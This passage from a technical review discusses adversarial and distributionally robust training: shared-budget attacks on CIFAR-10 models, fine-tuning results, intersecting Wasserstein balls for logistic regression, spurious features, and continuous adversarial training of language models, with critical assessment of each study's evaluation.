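The attack also needs a suitable loss. Cross-entropy can have a steep gradient on images that the network already misclassifies, so the attack uses part of its budget on images where it can't cause new errors. Bai and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss that is constant on misclassified images. They tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to withstand per-input attacks, on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255.

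| Attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Per-input, AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks) | 57.7% |
| Shared budget, cross-entropy | 61.3% |
| Shared budget, a loss common in per-input attacks | 79.0% |
| Shared budget, new loss | 45.5% |

In theory, the shared-budget adversary is at least as strong as the per-input one, but with the wrong loss it appeared up to 21 points weaker. Any attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so a network can look robust because the attack was poorly designed.

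The drop from 57.7% to 45.5% shows that robustness to one adversary does not fully carry over to the other. However, a shared budget allows larger changes to some images at the same radius. A factor of 1.96, for example, means moving an image by almost 16/255. The further an image moves, the harder it is to defend the assumption that its correct label stays the same, so the drop does not establish that these networks are unsafe in practice.

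Sensitivity analysis also gives a quick estimate of robustness. If the average loss is 0.5 overall and 2.0 on misclassified images, and the analysis predicts an average loss of 0.8 under attack, the network should keep at least $(2.0 - 0.8)/(2.0 - 0.5) = 80\%$ of its accuracy. Computing these bounds for 100 images took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, while AutoAttack took 3 to 39 minutes. But the estimate is valid only as the radius approaches zero. At a radius of 8/255, the lower bound exceeded the measured accuracy for some networks, so unlike the fixed-penalty bound, it cannot serve as a certificate.

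### Fine-tuning networks that already resist per-input attacks

Bai and colleagues (2025) used the attack for training. They took five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, added small random changes to the weights or reset the last layer, and trained for up to 20 more passes through the data. They used the TRADES objective but replaced its per-input limit with a shared budget of order 2. Each cell shows test accuracy (%) before and after this fine-tuning, with a radius of 8/255 for both attacks.

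| Original training of the network | No attack | Per-input attack | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| With extra photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| With 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| With 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

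All five networks became more accurate under the shared-budget attack, by 5.4 points on average, but less accurate without an attack, by 2.0 points on average. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) studies this kind of tradeoff for an adversary that may shift the whole test distribution. Under per-input attacks, three of the five networks lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points, so the claim by Bai and colleagues that their method maintains robustness to these attacks is only roughly true. They attribute the losses to fine-tuning on only the original 50,000 images, when the networks had been trained on far more data.

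The comparison has no control network that received the same extra training against per-input attacks. The two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 also improved against those attacks, so the extra training or the random weight changes may explain some of the gain. The evaluation also favours the new method because training and testing used the same type of shared-budget attack. The per-input tests used 20 steps of gradient ascent instead of AutoAttack.

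The results are also sensitive to the settings, and the table shows only the best configuration for each network. When Bai and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of the fourth network with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, its accuracy under the shared-budget attack fell to about 19%.

Sharing the budget requires more computation. Before each batch of 512 images, the method estimates $\Upsilon$ from a tenth of the training set, or 4,000 images. The attack computes 20 gradients for each image in the batch, 10,240 in total, so the estimate adds roughly 40% to the attack's gradient computations. With 20 million synthetic images, a tenth would be 2 million images per batch. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible and that their method would need smaller samples.

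### Small training sets

Adversarial training can overfit badly, producing a model that withstands attacks on its training inputs but fails under the same attacks on new ones. This problem is known as *robust overfitting*. In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) attribute it to two sources of error. The attack changes each test input, and the training sample differs from the true distribution. Perturbing each training input simulates the attack but doesn't account for the difference between the sample and the true distribution.

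Increasing the per-input limit does not solve the problem. The ball of infinite order keeps every label fixed, and it usually needs a very large radius to contain the true distribution. Selvi and colleagues therefore use two adversaries, one with a per-input limit $\alpha$ for the attack and the other with a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius $\varepsilon$ for sampling error. For logistic regression with fixed labels, the worst-case risk is

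$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i + \alpha\|w\|_*}\right) + \varepsilon\,\|w\|_*,$$

if both adversaries measure distance in the same way. In the one-dimensional example with $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 0.353. Selvi and colleagues also treat the case where the ball allows label changes, and the problem is still convex.

A ball large enough to contain the true distribution can make the model too cautious. If the designer has a second data set, such as synthetic data or data from another region, they can draw a ball around it too and keep only the distributions that lie in both. Suppose the training photographs have an average brightness of 0.50 and the radius is 0.10. Every distribution in an order-1 ball based on brightness has an average within one radius of the training average, so the true average lies between 0.40 and 0.60. If the second set has an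 average of 0.65 and a radius of 0.12, its range is 0.53 to 0.77, and the true average must lie between 0.53 and 0.60.

The second radius has to cover the distance between the two underlying distributions as well as sampling error. Experts sometimes know that distance, but more often they have to choose it by cross-validation. The distance doesn't shrink as the second data set grows, so the method is most useful when the main data set is small. If the second data set is irrelevant, a large enough radius removes its influence on the result.

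Exact training over the intersection is NP-hard, even with one example in each data set. Selvi and colleagues instead solve a convex approximation, which has one group of constraints for each combination of training example, auxiliary example and label. With 1,000 examples in each data set and two labels, that makes 2 million groups, so training with the smaller uncertainty set requires a lot of computation.

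The experiments covered ten UCI data sets, with ten runs on each. Each run used 15% of the data for training, another 45% to fit a generator of synthetic examples, and the remaining 40% for testing. Under attacks with a Euclidean limit of 0.05, intersecting the balls gave the lowest average error on every data set. The version with one ball came next, followed by adversarial training on the combined real and synthetic data, adversarial training on the real data alone, and ERM.

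One strength of the evaluation is that the worst attack on a linear model can be computed exactly from a formula. The evaluation also used cross-validation to tune all the methods. Access to synthetic data cannot explain the whole ranking, since the one-ball version had none and still did better than adversarial training on the combined data.

Regularisation is a more serious alternative explanation. With fixed labels, the ball only adds a penalty on the weights, and none of the competing methods had a tuned penalty of that kind. Selvi and colleagues found similar results with an attack strength of zero, where adversarial training is the same as ERM. In that case, at least, the benefit must come from protection against sampling error. This supports their claim that the problem is overfitting, but a comparison with penalised adversarial training would be needed to show whether the ball itself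 is necessary.

### Attacks and natural shifts

Adversarial training, which trains a model against small perturbations of its inputs, can increase the model's reliance on spurious features, patterns that fail when conditions change. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) finds that it leads models to use spurious features of any scale when perturbations are measured by either of two common distances, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all features ($\ell_1$) or the Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$).

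A linear model shows why. Suppose a human outline and a zebra crossing both have the value 1 in every training image that contains a pedestrian. These images get a score of 2 whether the model puts a weight of 2 on the outline or a weight of 1 on each feature. The per-input adversary can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. For Euclidean perturbations, $\|w\|_*$ is 2 with all the weight on the outline and 1.41 with the weight split, so robust training favors splitting the weight. For $\ell_1$ perturbations, the values are 2 and 1. If the adversary may change each feature by the same amount ($\ell_\infty$), both values are 2 and splitting the weight has no advantage. When the crossing later has the value −1 in an image with a pedestrian, the split model's score falls to zero, while the outline-only model's score stays at 2.

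A Wasserstein ball of order 1 with Euclidean distance penalises the same norm, so it creates the same preference. The choice of distance therefore matters more here than whether the limit applies to each input or to the average. Group DRO can directly target the spurious pattern when group labels are available, but neither of these approaches does.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested existing image models on shifts that arise in real data and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Only training on larger data sets helped broadly, but the gains were small and inconsistent, and even 1,000 times more data did not come close to restoring the lost accuracy.

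The paper recommends controlling for accuracy on the original data. Suppose a robust model falls from 80% to 70% under a shift, and an ordinary model falls from 90% to 75%. The robust model loses less accuracy but is still worse in both conditions. Comparing it with an ordinary model that also starts at 80% would show whether robust training helped. If that model also falls to 70%, robust training made no difference.

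### Language models

Searching over wordings while training a language model takes a lot of computation. *Continuous* adversarial training instead uses gradients to perturb the embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent the text. It resembles per-input training on images. Recent methods add a distributional component in different ways.

Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the embedding perturbations and place an f-divergence set around the training data. Their method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss after perturbation. They report substantially lower attack success rates than earlier continuous methods on several models, with similar amounts of computation and a similar effect on usefulness. Comparing usefulness is essential because a model that refuses every request also has an attack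 success rate of zero.

Reweighting had already helped in classification. In the experiments that Birrell and Shen cite, it also helped to let the adversary exceed the per-input limit but penalize it for doing so.

Reweighting still depends on which prompts the developer collected. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that current methods leave models open to simple rewording because the training prompts cover too little of what people write. They use a diffusion language model to generate varied, plausible prompts and responses, then apply continuous adversarial training to them. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. This approach improves the nominal distribution instead of enlarging the uncertainty set around it, but prompts that the generator never produces are still missing from training.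 A fair test would give standard adversarial training the same generated prompts, to separate the effect of better data from that of the training method.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* addresses ordinary changes in wording and format, with no attacker involved. Compared with the same training without reweighting, reweighting difficult spans of text raised scores by 4.4 percentage points (22 problems) on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and by 2.7 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Higher scores on fixed benchmarks could come from better learning on hard steps as well as from robustness. A more direct test would measure how much each model's accuracy varies across several wordings of the same problems.
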